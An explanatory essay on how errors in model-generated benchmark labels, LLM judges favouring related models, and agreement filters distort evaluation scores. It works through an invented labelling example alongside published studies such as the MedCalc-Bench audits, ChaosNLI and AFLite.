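After the visible check, 77 of the company's 1,000 reference labels are wrong, and 60 of those are the labelling model's errors that the checker accepted. These 60 errors aren't random, so a tested model's score depends partly on how closely it resembles the labelling model. Random errors at the same rate would lower every good model's score, but a much better model would still come out clearly ahead.

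### Three models scored on the same labels

Suppose the company tests three models. The first is the labelling model itself, which gives every reply the same label as before. The second is equally accurate, labelling 850 replies correctly, but its errors are independent of those in the reference labels. The third labels 970 correctly, and its errors are also independent. Because there are only two labels, a tested model matches the reference label whenever both are right or both are wrong.

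The labelling model got 850 replies right, but the checker wrongly changed 17 of those labels, so the model matches the final labels on 833 of them. It also matches the 60 wrong labels that came from it, for a total of 893 matches.

The match counts for the other two models are averages. The reference label is right on 923 replies, and the second model is right on 85% of those, which gives 784.6 matches. On the 77 replies with a wrong reference label, it makes the same mistake 15% of the time, which adds 11.6. The third model matches the reference label on 97% of the 923 replies and 3% of the 77.

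| Tested model | True accuracy | Matches on correct labels | Matches on wrong labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling model | 85% | 833 | 60 | 89.3% |
| Equally good, independent errors | 85% | 784.6 | 11.6 | 79.6% |
| Much better, independent errors | 97% | 895.3 | 2.3 | 89.8% |

The best model makes a fifth as many errors as the labelling model but scores only half a point higher, a gap too small to detect with 1,000 replies. A model with independent errors would have to be right about 96.5% of the time to match the labelling model's score.

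The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let t be the tested model's error rate, w the share of reference labels that are wrong, and b the share of items on which both are wrong. Both are right on 1 − t − w + b of the items (subtracting t and w removes the overlap twice, so b goes back in once). Adding the items on which both are wrong gives

score = 1 − t − w + 2b

True accuracy is 1 − t, so the labels shift the score by 2b − w. A model's score rises if it repeats more than half of the wrong labels and falls if it repeats fewer. The labelling model repeats 60 of the 77 wrong labels, which raises its score by 4.3 points. A perfect model repeats none, so it scores 92.3% instead of 100%. Shared errors may also explain part of the rise in GPT-4's F1 in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

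The independence assumption is doubtful even here, because both models would probably struggle with the 300 hard replies. If the second model had the labelling model's accuracy on each group (94% on easy replies and 64% on hard ones), and the checker was equally reliable on both groups, the second model would score 81.0% instead of 79.6%. Real models may have much more in common than their accuracy on each group.

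### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. In one collection, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In another, with 349 models and usually ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 have no publicly stated connection, yet they gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

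The two collections point to different causes. In the larger one, a shared developer and a shared architecture each raised two models' agreement on errors by about 7 or 8 points, and accuracy mattered less. In the smaller one, a shared developer added only about 2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added more than 5.

Kim and colleagues also tried using the most accurate model from each company as the answer key. Each key tended to overstate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and to understate the accuracy of stronger ones. The company's benchmark would distort scores in the same way, though less severely because people have corrected some of the labels.

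The 60% figure doesn't transfer directly to a benchmark with two labels, where models that are both wrong always agree. There, it matters more whether they are wrong on the same items. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) builds on a measure of this called error consistency, which is based on the share of items that two models both get right or both get wrong. It subtracts the overlap expected from their accuracies, much as kappa subtracts chance agreement. The paper's own version also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how much probability each model assigns to each option. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when only models from different developers were compared. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

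*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports error correlations that apply to the two-label case, because its judges chose the better of two responses from RewardBench. Errors by frontier models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, where 0 means that errors coincide only by chance. The average among Gemini models was 0.40, so using different providers did not make errors more independent.

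With a correlation of 0.42, the second model in the example would share about 76 of its 150 errors with the labelling model, instead of the 22 or 23 expected by chance. If the checker accepted shared errors as often as other errors, the second model would score 83.7%, close to its true accuracy of 85%. Shared errors help the best model less because it has few to share. Even if it shared all 30 of its errors with the labelling model, the best model would score only 91.7%, and its true lead of 12 points would shrink to 2.4.

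*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that the models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction and the human figures come from different questions.

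### Whether models favour their relatives

Two models that misread the policy in the same way will each mark the other's mistake as correct, even if neither favours the other. Favouring is a separate problem that arises when a model judges model-written text, as in the company's benchmark. A labelling model that is lenient towards replies in its own family's style would mark some violations in those replies as "complies". Related models that make the same mistake might then score higher when the company tests them.

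*Play Favorites* (2025) points out that a model may rate its own answers highly because they are better, which makes bias hard to establish. Researchers therefore need a separate measure of quality.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct, without showing them the known right answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model was less accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose errors were more similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Shared errors could explain much of this, but the effect on the ranking is the same whatever the cause.

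Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, isolated the influence of training. They trained copies of a small model, called students, on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then had the same large models judge the students against each other. They measured the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If each judge gave its own student 62% of the wins and the other judge gave that student 38%, the average would be 50% and the result 24%.

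| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Average bias |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| One trained on the other's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures come from GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral-7B as the small model. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the bias was close to zero. That may mean that neither favours its own students, or that their judgements are so similar that both favour the same students, which the measure can't detect.

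The bias was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger on subjective ones. Much of the bias came from style. In a later run, having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style reduced the bias for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges couldn't reliably identify text from their own students, so a builder can't rule out the bias by asking a judge to identify the author.

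*Who Judges Matters* (2026) reached a similar result with open-weight models. It compared the support each answer received from its own family's judge with the support it received from other judges, and every family favoured its own answers. Controlling for people's judgements of the answers barely changed the effect (0.382 against 0.370), so better answers don't explain it. Judges also tended to support text that was more predictable to them, and controlling for that cut the effect by 61%.

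Other researchers have looked for signs that models favour their own family's work and found little. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 score descriptions from four models. Gemini gave the GPT descriptions 0.58 on average, while GPT gave them 0.48. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) tested whether models do better on items that a member of their own family wrote. Three of the four families did slightly worse, and Claude did 2 points better.

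The disagreement probably reflects differences between the tasks. Favouring can affect judgements of style and overall quality more than checks of something specific. It can have little effect on the company's easy replies, but the hard ones need the kind of judgement on which Li and colleagues found more bias. Shared errors are the better established danger, and they can distort scores on either kind of task.

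### The case of MedCalc-Bench

The labels of MedCalc-Bench show how such errors can survive human review in a published benchmark. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models can work out medical scores, such as pneumonia severity, from a patient's notes. The team chose 55 calculators popular with doctors and gathered more than 180,000 public patient notes. GPT-3.5 matched notes to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the values each calculator needed, and scripts turned those values into an answer. When suitable notes ran out, the team used templates or had clinicians write new ones. The test set has 1,047 items.

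The paper describes these items as "manually reviewed". According to its main text, medical professionals verified and corrected the extracted values. According to the appendix, the paper's authors verified them, though these may be the same people. The review it describes covers GPT-4's part of the work, but errors could also enter through GPT-3.5's matching or the scripts.

GPT-4 also scored highest of the eight models in the original test, at 50.9%. Some of its lead may have come from repeating its own extraction errors, but we can't tell how much from the published scores.

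#### The audit's three phases

Ye and colleagues audited the test set in three phases. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro examined each label five times, together with the values and rules behind it, and could search the web for the correct formula. Labels flagged in at least four runs counted as likely errors, and there were 279 of these (26.6%). A physician checked seven of them and agreed with Gemini on all seven.

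In the second phase, Gemini calculated each answer from the notes and the question, without seeing the old label. It could also mark the score as not computable. The researchers kept a new label when at least four of five runs agreed, or three if another was very close, which gave them 887 labels. Of these, 220 differed from the old label by more than 5%, and another 66 were marked not computable. These 286 labels make up 27.3% of the test set.

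Errors came from all three parts of the original process. GPT-4 recorded one patient's haemoglobin value as albumin, giving an albumin level no living person could have. One script counted a value twice. One item required a sodium correction for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low.

In the third phase, three physicians worked through 50 items on which the old and new labels disagreed strongly, in most cases without seeing either label. They agreed with the old label on 10 items (20%) and with the new one on 37 (74%). The 20% can't be generalized to the whole benchmark, because the researchers chose these items because their labels disagreed.

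Ye and colleagues call 27% a minimum because Gemini couldn't resolve the other 160 items, and some of their labels must be wrong. But the physicians agreed with the old label on a fifth of the disputed items they reviewed. At that rate, about 57 of the 286 disputed labels would be acceptable, and the share of bad labels would fall to about 22%, not counting errors among the unresolved items. The similar result from the first phase adds little support because the same model produced both figures.

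A second audit, *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026), relied more on comparing the calculators' code with the clinical sources and less on rereading the notes. It found more than 20 errors. In one script, for example, a misspelling of "liver disease" removed the points for that condition from every patient who had it. Such errors don't depend on how any language model reads the notes, so they lower the scores of good models fairly evenly. GPT-4's extraction errors are more likely to favour models that misread notes in the same way.

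#### Effects on scores and training

In February 2026, Ye and colleagues tested four frontier models, which scored 62.5% to 69.4% on the 887 items against the old labels and 16 to 23 points higher against the new ones. Most answers in MedCalc-Bench are numbers, so a model rarely matches a wrong label by accident, and an accurate model loses a point on nearly every wrong label. The old and new labels agree on only 601 of the 887 items, so a model that reproduced every new label would score about 68% against the old ones. The old labels could therefore hardly distinguish an excellent model from a good one.

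The new labels could also distort scores because they favour models that make the same errors as Gemini. The physicians disagreed with 13 of the 50 new labels they checked. If that rate held for all 286 disputed items, about 74 of the new labels would be wrong, so some of the rise of 16 to 23 points may be false.

Some separate evidence suggests that the old labels understated how well models perform. Khandekar's team later released revised versions of the benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 80.5% on one of them, compared with 62.6% on the original. Part of that rise could come from easier questions, because the revision replaced about 70% of the items and annotations.

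Wrong labels can also affect training. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by rewarding answers that matched the labels, and changed only the set of labels between copies. On the 50 items with physicians' answers, the copy trained on the new labels scored 51.9% and the other 38.4%, a difference of 13.5 points. The published interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points looks too narrow to include the uncertainty from sampling only 50 items.

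The researchers also picked these items for the disagreement between their old and new labels, so they show the effect at its largest. The gap was 8.7 points on the full 887, where the new labels served as the answer key and so favoured the copy trained on the same kind of label. On three other medical test sets it was about 1 point. Better labels probably did help, but a builder should expect a gap smaller than 13.5 points across a whole benchmark.

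Only one physician worked on each of the 50 items, so the audit can't show how often two physicians would have agreed. The physicians' comments suggest they would sometimes have disagreed. Many notes cover weeks of treatment with no indication of which day the score should describe. Guidelines also differ. To convert high doses of methadone to a morphine equivalent, an older rule multiplies them by 12 and a newer one by 4.7. On such items, a "wrong" label may be one of several defensible answers.

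Corrections also take time to reach users. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) uses a corrected release and cites the audits as a reason. But Anthropic didn't name the version it used when it published MedCalc-Bench results in January 2026, and Ye and colleagues came closer to reproducing its figures with the original version.

### Reducing the distortion

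The simplest remedy is to choose a labelling model from a different family than the models under test. This should reduce favouring, which in Li and colleagues' experiment weakened as the labelling model and the tested model became less closely related. It helps less with shared errors, because frontier models from different providers were as correlated as Gemini models were with each other. It's also impractical for a public benchmark, since the developers of almost every major family will eventually want to use the benchmark.

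A builder could instead combine labels from several model families. But *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families carried about as much information as two independent judges, and together they did no better than the best one alone. Similarly, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

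Combining strong and weak models makes the panel more varied. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, adding five open-weight models to six frontier ones raised the number of effectively independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote wasn't always the most accurate, so a builder may have to give up some accuracy to get more independence. A panel's labels no longer follow one model, but they still repeat mistakes that many models make, so a tested model that avoids those mistakes will lose points.

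Another option is to have a model from a different family check the first model's labels. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) gave models questions with misleading cues. When the cue was a false appeal to authority, Qwen2.5-72B was right 66.5% of the time, and a second check within its own family raised this to 74.0%. GPT-4o worked better as the checker on three of the four kinds of cue. No checker is best for every kind of bias, so the company would have to test candidates on its own replies.

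Leaving the labelling model out of the ranking is easy and worth doing, but other models can still benefit from its errors. Suppose a close relative is also right on 850 replies and shares 120 of its 150 errors with the labelling model. It would score 87.0%, while the equally good model with independent errors would still score 79.6%. Excluding the whole family would be safer, but it would leave out models that many readers want to compare. Models from other families could also gain from errors they happen to share with the labelling model.

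The most informative remedy is to report a separate score on items that people labelled blind. The company can reuse the 200 random replies on which it hid the model's label when measuring anchoring. The labelling model would score about 80% on those instead of 89.3%. The two models with independent errors would drop by only 2 or 3 points, because blind labels contain more errors overall (11% against 7.7%) but don't follow the labelling model. A much larger drop for one model or family is therefore a sign that the checked labels favour it.

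Scoring against the blind labels also restores much of the best model's lead. The best model would score about 87% and lead the labelling model by 7 points instead of half a point. With 200 replies, that lead has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the blind labels can reveal a large distortion but can't rank models that are close together. Even blind labels will repeat some of the models' errors, because people and models find some of the same replies hard.

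## How keeping only agreed items changes difficulty

Many benchmark builders don't resolve disagreements between the person and the model, but use an agreement filter, which keeps only the items that both label the same way. The remaining labels are more accurate. But people and models both make more mistakes on hard items, so they disagree on them more often, and the filter removes a larger share of the hard items than of the easy ones. Tested models therefore score higher than they would on the full set.

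### The filter applied to the example

Suppose the person in the invented example labels all 1,000 replies blind, and the company keeps the replies on which the person and the labelling model agree. If their errors are independent within each group of replies, they are both right or both wrong at these rates:

easy replies: 0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.896

hard replies: 0.64 × 0.75 + 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.57

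The company keeps about 627 of the 700 easy replies and 171 of the 300 hard ones, or 798 in total. It loses 10% of the easy replies and 43% of the hard ones, so the share of hard replies falls from 30% to 21%.

Now take a tested model that is right on 90% of easy replies and 60% of hard ones, with errors independent of both labellers'. Its accuracy is 81.0% on the full set and 83.6% on the filtered one. In general,

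rise in accuracy = (h − h′) × (a − b)

where h and h′ are the hard share before and after filtering, and a and b are the model's accuracy on easy and hard items. Here that is (0.30 − 0.214) × 30 points, or 2.6 points. A model that is equally good on both groups gains nothing. The models that gain most are those that do much worse on hard items.

A stricter filter has a larger effect. Suppose a second person, as accurate as the first, also labels every reply blind, and the company keeps only the replies whose three labels all match.

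| | All replies, one person's labels | Model and one person agree | Model and two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies kept | 1,000 | 798 | 709 |
| Hard replies | 30% | 21% | 16% |
| Wrong labels | 11% | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| Tested model's true accuracy | 81.0% | 83.6% | 85.1% |
| Tested model's score | 76.7% | 82.7% | 84.9% |
| Labelling model's score | 79.8% | 100% | 100% |

The tested model loses more points to wrong labels than it gains from them, so its score is lower than its true accuracy. When the company filters with one person, the score rises by 6.0 points. Of that rise, 2.6 points come from the easier mix of replies and 3.4 from cleaner labels, but someone who sees only the score can't separate the two effects.

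The labelling model scores 100% by construction, because its label is the reference label for every reply the filter keeps. Its true accuracy on those replies is 96.4%, since it and the person gave the same wrong label to 29 of them.

### The case for filtering

The filter removes 81 of the person's 110 errors and cuts the share of wrong labels from 11% to 3.6%. It also removes 121 replies that the person had labelled correctly, so the company loses 202 replies in total.

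Cleaner labels can separate models more clearly even though the replies are easier. Against the person's labels on the full set, a perfect model would score 89.0%, which is 12.3 points more than the tested model. On the filtered set, the perfect model would score 96.4% and lead by 13.7 points.

The filter barely changes the score gap between two models that differ only on hard replies. If one model is right on 60% of hard replies and the other on 80%, their scores are 3.0 points apart before filtering and 2.9 after. The filter removes 129 hard replies, but the person's labels were right on only 63% of them, so they contributed little to the gap.

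A filtered benchmark can therefore rank models about as well as the original, as long as none of them resembles the labelling model. It is much less suitable for absolute claims, such as how often a model will judge real replies correctly when the company uses it. It also can't support a separate score for hard replies, because 16% of the remaining labels on them are wrong, compared with 0.3% on easy ones. Hard replies account for 27 of the 29 wrong labels that remain (93%).

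Assuming independent errors understates how many wrong labels pass the filter when the same hard replies mislead both people and models. Suppose the person and the model were both wrong on 50 hard replies instead of 27, with their individual accuracy unchanged. The filter would keep 844 replies, and 6.2% of their labels would be wrong. The company would see agreement rise from 80% to 84% and might conclude that its labels were better.

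### Tested models that share the labelling model's errors

An agreement filter can be unfair to some models even when labelling is blind. Suppose a second tested model is also right on 90% of easy replies and 60% of hard ones, but shares 100 of the labelling model's 150 errors, 28 on easy replies and 72 on hard ones. By chance, the two models would share about 47. Their error correlation is about 0.5, somewhat above the average of 0.42 that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reported for frontier models from different providers.

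| Tested model | Score on all replies, person's labels | Score on filtered replies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| Shares 100 of the labelling model's errors | 76.7% | 89.3% |

The two models are equally accurate and score equally against the person's labels, but after filtering the second leads by 6.6 points. On about 81 of the 100 errors that the second model shares with the labelling model, the person chose the right label and so disagreed with the labelling model. The filter drops those replies, so the second model's mistakes on them no longer count. On the other 19, the person made the same mistake, so the reference label is wrong and the second model is marked correct for matching it.

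Most of this advantage comes from the choice of items, so correcting every wrong label left after filtering would remove only the rest. The company can detect the problem by also scoring each model on all 1,000 replies, using the person's labels. A model that gains much more from the filter than others probably shares errors with the labelling model.

### Scores on items that divide people

The example assumes that tested models do worse on items that labellers dispute. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues tested this in *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), using tweets about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter. Five crowdworkers labelled each of 10,753 tweets as offensive or not. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on tweets where at least four of the five agreed, then tested it separately at each level of agreement. They balanced the sets by label and topic so that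 neither would explain the result. F1 was 0.86 on tweets with unanimous labels, 0.77 on those with a four-to-one split, and 0.57 on those with a three-to-two split.

They found the same pattern in OffensEval 2020, a competition in which most entries had scored above 0.90. New crowdworkers relabelled 1,173 of its test tweets and were unanimous on 76% of them. The 81 entries they analysed had an average F1 of 0.92 on the unanimous tweets, 0.82 on the four-to-one tweets and 0.66 on the three-to-two tweets. Weighting these scores by the number of tweets gives about 0.88 overall, so keeping only the unanimous tweets would have added roughly 4 points. This is an estimate because F1 scores don't average exactly.

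Classifiers may score low on tweets that split annotators three to two because the majority label is wrong more often on those tweets, even if they are no harder to classify. The benchmark would then count some correct answers as errors.

A dataset called ChaosNLI helps to separate these explanations because it has 100 labels per item. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected them for 4,645 items from three benchmarks. In two of these, SNLI and MNLI, people read a short context and decide whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. In the third, αNLI, they choose which of two events better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy:

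entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of people who chose each label. Entropy is zero if all 100 people choose the same label, and it is highest if they split evenly. The accuracy of BERT and similar models fell from about 0.9 on the items with the most agreement to about 0.5 on those with the least, where some did no better than chance.

Unreliable labels can't explain the whole fall in model scores. When another 100 people labelled a sample of 200 items from each benchmark, their majority matched the original 100-person majority on 97% of αNLI items, 94% of SNLI items and 86% of MNLI items. But where people split almost evenly, the majority label is close to arbitrary, so a score near chance on those items is little evidence of a model's ability.

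#### Results with newer models

More capable models still do worse on disputed items. *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (2023) tested several language models on the 100 most disputed ChaosNLI items, and the most accurate, Flan-T5-XXL, got 52% right. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis with base versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral models. On all three benchmarks, the accuracy of the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, fell clearly as disagreement rose. The trend was weaker for the 8B model, which also did poorly on many of the items people agreed about.

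Madaan and colleagues also read 40 of the 405B model's supposed errors on MNLI and found some ambiguity in every one. As models improve, they stop missing the clear items, so a growing share of their errors falls on items that people dispute. An agreement filter removes those items, which makes strong models look closer to perfect than they are.

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) uses much longer texts. Five people rated each of about 30,000 possible next turns in a conversation, including how closely it matched what a professional writer had written. A language model's yes-or-no verdicts agreed with the most common human rating at a rate of 0.93 where all five people agreed, 0.80 where three or four did, and 0.755 where only two did. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. A benchmark builder who required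 unanimity would discard the rest and report 0.93, which would be a poor guide to typical conversations.

*Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) found a similar difference between features of a ritual. Models had a mean F1 of 0.57 on whether a ritual involved singing, a feature on which two people agreed with a kappa of 0.92. Mean F1 was 0.31 on two features with a human kappa below 0.40. This is weaker evidence because it compares only three features, and F1 also tends to be lower for rare features.

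A model's confidence may not help a builder find items that annotators disagree on. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, report that models perform poorly on offensive language when annotators disagree about it, and are often overconfident in these cases.

Stronger models will probably do better on disputed items that have a right answer, but they can't do much better on items where annotators split evenly, since no single label can match more than about half of the annotators.

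### Two recent benchmarks built with a filter

The filter used to build ContentBench may have made the benchmark easy. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write social media posts about academic research. Those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 then sorted the posts into five categories, such as genuine praise and sarcastic critique. Haman kept a post only if all three models chose the same category, and reviewed the 1,000 that remained. The best cheap models matched the labels on 97% to 99% of posts.

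The filter can account for only a small part of those scores. Half of the benchmark is a core set of 500 posts, balanced across the five categories, and the three models all agreed on 500 of the 518 candidates for it. Even if a cheap model had got all 18 rejected posts wrong, including them would have lowered its score on the core set by at most 3.5 points. The posts were easy mainly because Haman's prompt specified text that a person could interpret easily. The prompt also specified posts that would mislead a typical model, but they were evidently clear to strong models as well.

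Shared errors may have raised some models' scores slightly. Gemini models had the four highest scores, from 99.2% to 99.8%, and a larger Gemini model helped to write and label the posts. GPT-5 Mini, from the same family as another labeller, came fifth with 99.0%. But these differences are small, and the cheap Gemini models may just be good at the task. Haman reviewed every label, which gives some protection, but he could see the existing labels, and reviewers who can see them tend to leave errors in place. He accurately describes the scores as performance on clearly classifiable posts, since those are what a unanimity rule keeps.

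Ye and colleagues' rescoring of MedCalc-Bench needs a similar qualification because it left out the 160 items that Gemini couldn't resolve, which are probably harder than average.

In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) tested whether their filter made a dataset easier. The dataset consists of pairs of conversations between a customer and an AI agent. The researchers instructed the agent to behave better in one conversation of each pair, and that conversation is the reference label. Two small models compared each pair without access to the instructions, and the filter kept a pair only if both models preferred the labelled conversation. Three people also judged each of 150 unfiltered pairs. Their majority matched the label on 73.3% of all 150 and on 84.6% of the 104 that passed the filter.

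The people rated their confidence in each judgement from 0 (a guess) to 2 (certain). Their average confidence was 1.49 for all 150 pairs and 1.51 for the pairs that passed the filter. Chang and colleagues conclude that filtering doesn't make the data trivial. That seems right, but the filter could still have made the data somewhat easier. It removed only 46 pairs, and the researchers estimate that they could not have detected a difference smaller than about 0.20. People can also be confident and wrong, so confidence is an imperfect measure of difficulty.

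Other figures from the same study suggest that harder pairs were more likely to disappear.

| Kind of pair | Survived the filter | Average accuracy of 25 tested models |
|---|---|---|
| Judged on friendliness | 84% | 79.5% |
| Judged on task resolution | 72% | 67.9% |
| Judged on clarity | 52% | 62.0% |
| Bad against good instructions | 78% | 73.6% |
| Adequate against good instructions | 59% | 63.4% |

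The survival rates come from the 150 pairs that people judged, and the accuracies come from the finished dataset. Each criterion started with 50 pairs, but friendliness made up 40% of the pairs that survived and clarity 25%. Given the accuracies in the table, this change in the mix of criteria would by itself raise an average model's score by about 1.3 points.

Chang and colleagues reversed most of this shift by generating new conversations for each rejected pair, with up to two further attempts. In the finished set of 1,000 pairs, 35.5% concern friendliness and 31.6% clarity, so the effect of the mix falls to about 0.3 points. But the new pairs had to pass the same filter, so the new clarity pairs may still be easier than the ones they replaced.

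### Filters that keep the items models fail

Some builders filter in the opposite direction, removing items that a model gets right, usually because existing benchmarks have become too easy. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied one such method, AFLite. It trains many simple classifiers on a language model's internal representations of the items, removes the items that most of these classifiers label correctly, and repeats this on the rest. The researchers ran AFLite with each of 18 models as the filter, on MNLI, SNLI and two sets of commonsense questions, and scored all 18 models on the remaining items.

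The filtered sets were much harder. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MNLI set, which has three labels, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking also changed considerably with the choice of filter. Nearly every model dropped several places when it was the filter, except the weakest, which were already near the bottom, and none rose. An agreement filter gives the labelling model a perfect score, while AFLite makes the filter model score lower than equally good models.

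Phang and colleagues also used the original labels from five crowdworkers to measure agreement on the surviving items. The stronger the filter model, the less the crowdworkers had agreed on the items it left. Agreement was high on the items that AFLite removed in its first round, whichever filter model the researchers used.

The company would get a similar result if it kept only the 202 replies that its agreement filter drops and used the person's labels for them. About 64% of these replies would be hard. The labelling model would score 0%, because the person disagreed with it on every one. But 40% of the person's labels on these replies would be wrong, so a perfect model would score only 60%, and the tested model with independent errors would score 53%. A true gap of 29 points on these replies would shrink to 7. With so few replies, chance could easily change the order of models closer together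 than that.

Asking people to write items that a model fails can have the same bias against that model. Phang and colleagues examined ANLI, an inference benchmark whose writers tried to mislead particular models. In the two rounds that targeted RoBERTa-large, that model scored well below chance, while most others scored around chance. The largest DeBERTa models did better, so the items weren't simply unanswerable.

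### Hard, ambiguous or mislabelled

Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the low-agreement items that AFLite selected were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. An agreement filter drops all three kinds, although removing each has different consequences.

A hard item has a right answer that labellers often miss. Dropping it makes the benchmark easier and removes a case that could have distinguished strong models from weak ones. An ambiguous item supports more than one answer because the text lacks context or the guideline is vague. A benchmark that marks answers right or wrong can drop it without losing a fair question. A mislabelled item may have a right answer that is plain to anyone who looks carefully, and correcting the label would make the item usable.

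Two items in ChaosNLI show how different causes can produce the same disagreement. One context describes a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on, and the statement is that she is listening to music. The other describes a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety with it. On each item, three of the five original annotators chose "definitely correct" and two chose "neither". When 100 new people labelled the items, 93 chose "neither" for the headphones, presumably because someone can wear headphones without playing anything. For the parachute they split 50 to 50. The original label on the first item was almost certainly a mistake, while the second item is ambiguous, but nobody could have told the two cases apart from the five original labels.

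Mistaken labels are common when the original vote was close. Nie and colleagues chose only SNLI and MNLI items on which exactly three of the five original labels matched. The majority of 100 people chose a different label from the original on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items.

More votes don't help with a hard item if most people make the same mistake. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, 79% of crowdworkers rejected an electricity figure that was correct but confusing. Adding another 100 crowdworkers would have made the wrong answer look more certain. Labeling that item correctly requires someone who knows the accounting rule behind the figure.

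The two models that filtered PADMÉ's pairs also disagreed with the labels for different reasons. One rejected 36 of the 150 pairs that people judged, and the human majority agreed with 22 of those rejections, so most of the labels it removed were probably wrong. The other rejected another 10, but people supported the original label on 8 of them. The comparison is rough because 10 pairs is a small sample and the three people were unanimous on only about half of the 150. Still, a builder who only counted rejections would miss this difference between the models.

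Majority labels can be informative even when the vote is close. Leonardelli and colleagues read tweets whose annotators had split three to two and found that the disagreements came mostly from differences of interpretation rather than carelessness. Some tweets needed context, such as one about throwing "this clowns bike" off a bridge, and others were rhetorical questions or general expressions of anger. They also trained a classifier on these tweets alone, once with the majority labels and once with random ones. F1 was 0.64 with the majority labels and 0.51 with the random ones.

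Every reply in the example has a right answer, so none of the company's 202 dropped replies is ambiguous, but a real set would contain some ambiguous replies. If an expert checked a random 50 of the 202 against the policy, the company could estimate the shares that are hard, ambiguous and mislabelled, each to within about 12 percentage points. It could then judge how much of any rise in scores after filtering came from better labels and how much from an easier test.

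## Keeping coverage and handling contested items

People disagree more about some subjects, languages and kinds of reply than about others, so an agreement filter changes what a benchmark covers as well as how hard it is. A category can shrink to a handful of items while the benchmark keeps the same name and description.

### Which categories a filter thins

In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) reported agreement by subject and by language. They gave ten language models 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages, on subjects such as caste, religion and health. GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 replies as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous, and 18 bilingual annotators labelled a sample of 3,000. Kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators was 0.71 for prompts that asked for harmful instructions and 0.56 for deliberately tricky or ambiguous prompts. By language, it ranged from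 0.69 for Hindi to 0.57 for Nepali.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri didn't filter by agreement, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how many replies a filter would have dropped. If both labellers used the four labels as often as GPT-4o did overall, chance agreement would be about 0.34. The kappa of 0.71 for replies about harmful instructions would then mean that the labellers matched on 81% of them, so a filter would drop 19%. The kappa of 0.56 for replies to ambiguous prompts would mean that they matched on 71%, so a filter would drop 29%. It would drop about 20% of the Hindi replies and 28% of the Nepali ones. With roughly 300 sampled replies per category, the gap between the categories is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between Hindi and Nepali could be, since they have the highest and lowest agreement of twelve languages with about 250 replies each.

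Kappa alone doesn't determine which categories would lose the largest share of items to filtering. Harmless prompts had a kappa of 0.68, slightly below the figure for harmful instructions, but most replies to them were safe. If 80% of those replies were safe, a filter would keep about 89% of them, a larger share than in the harmful category.

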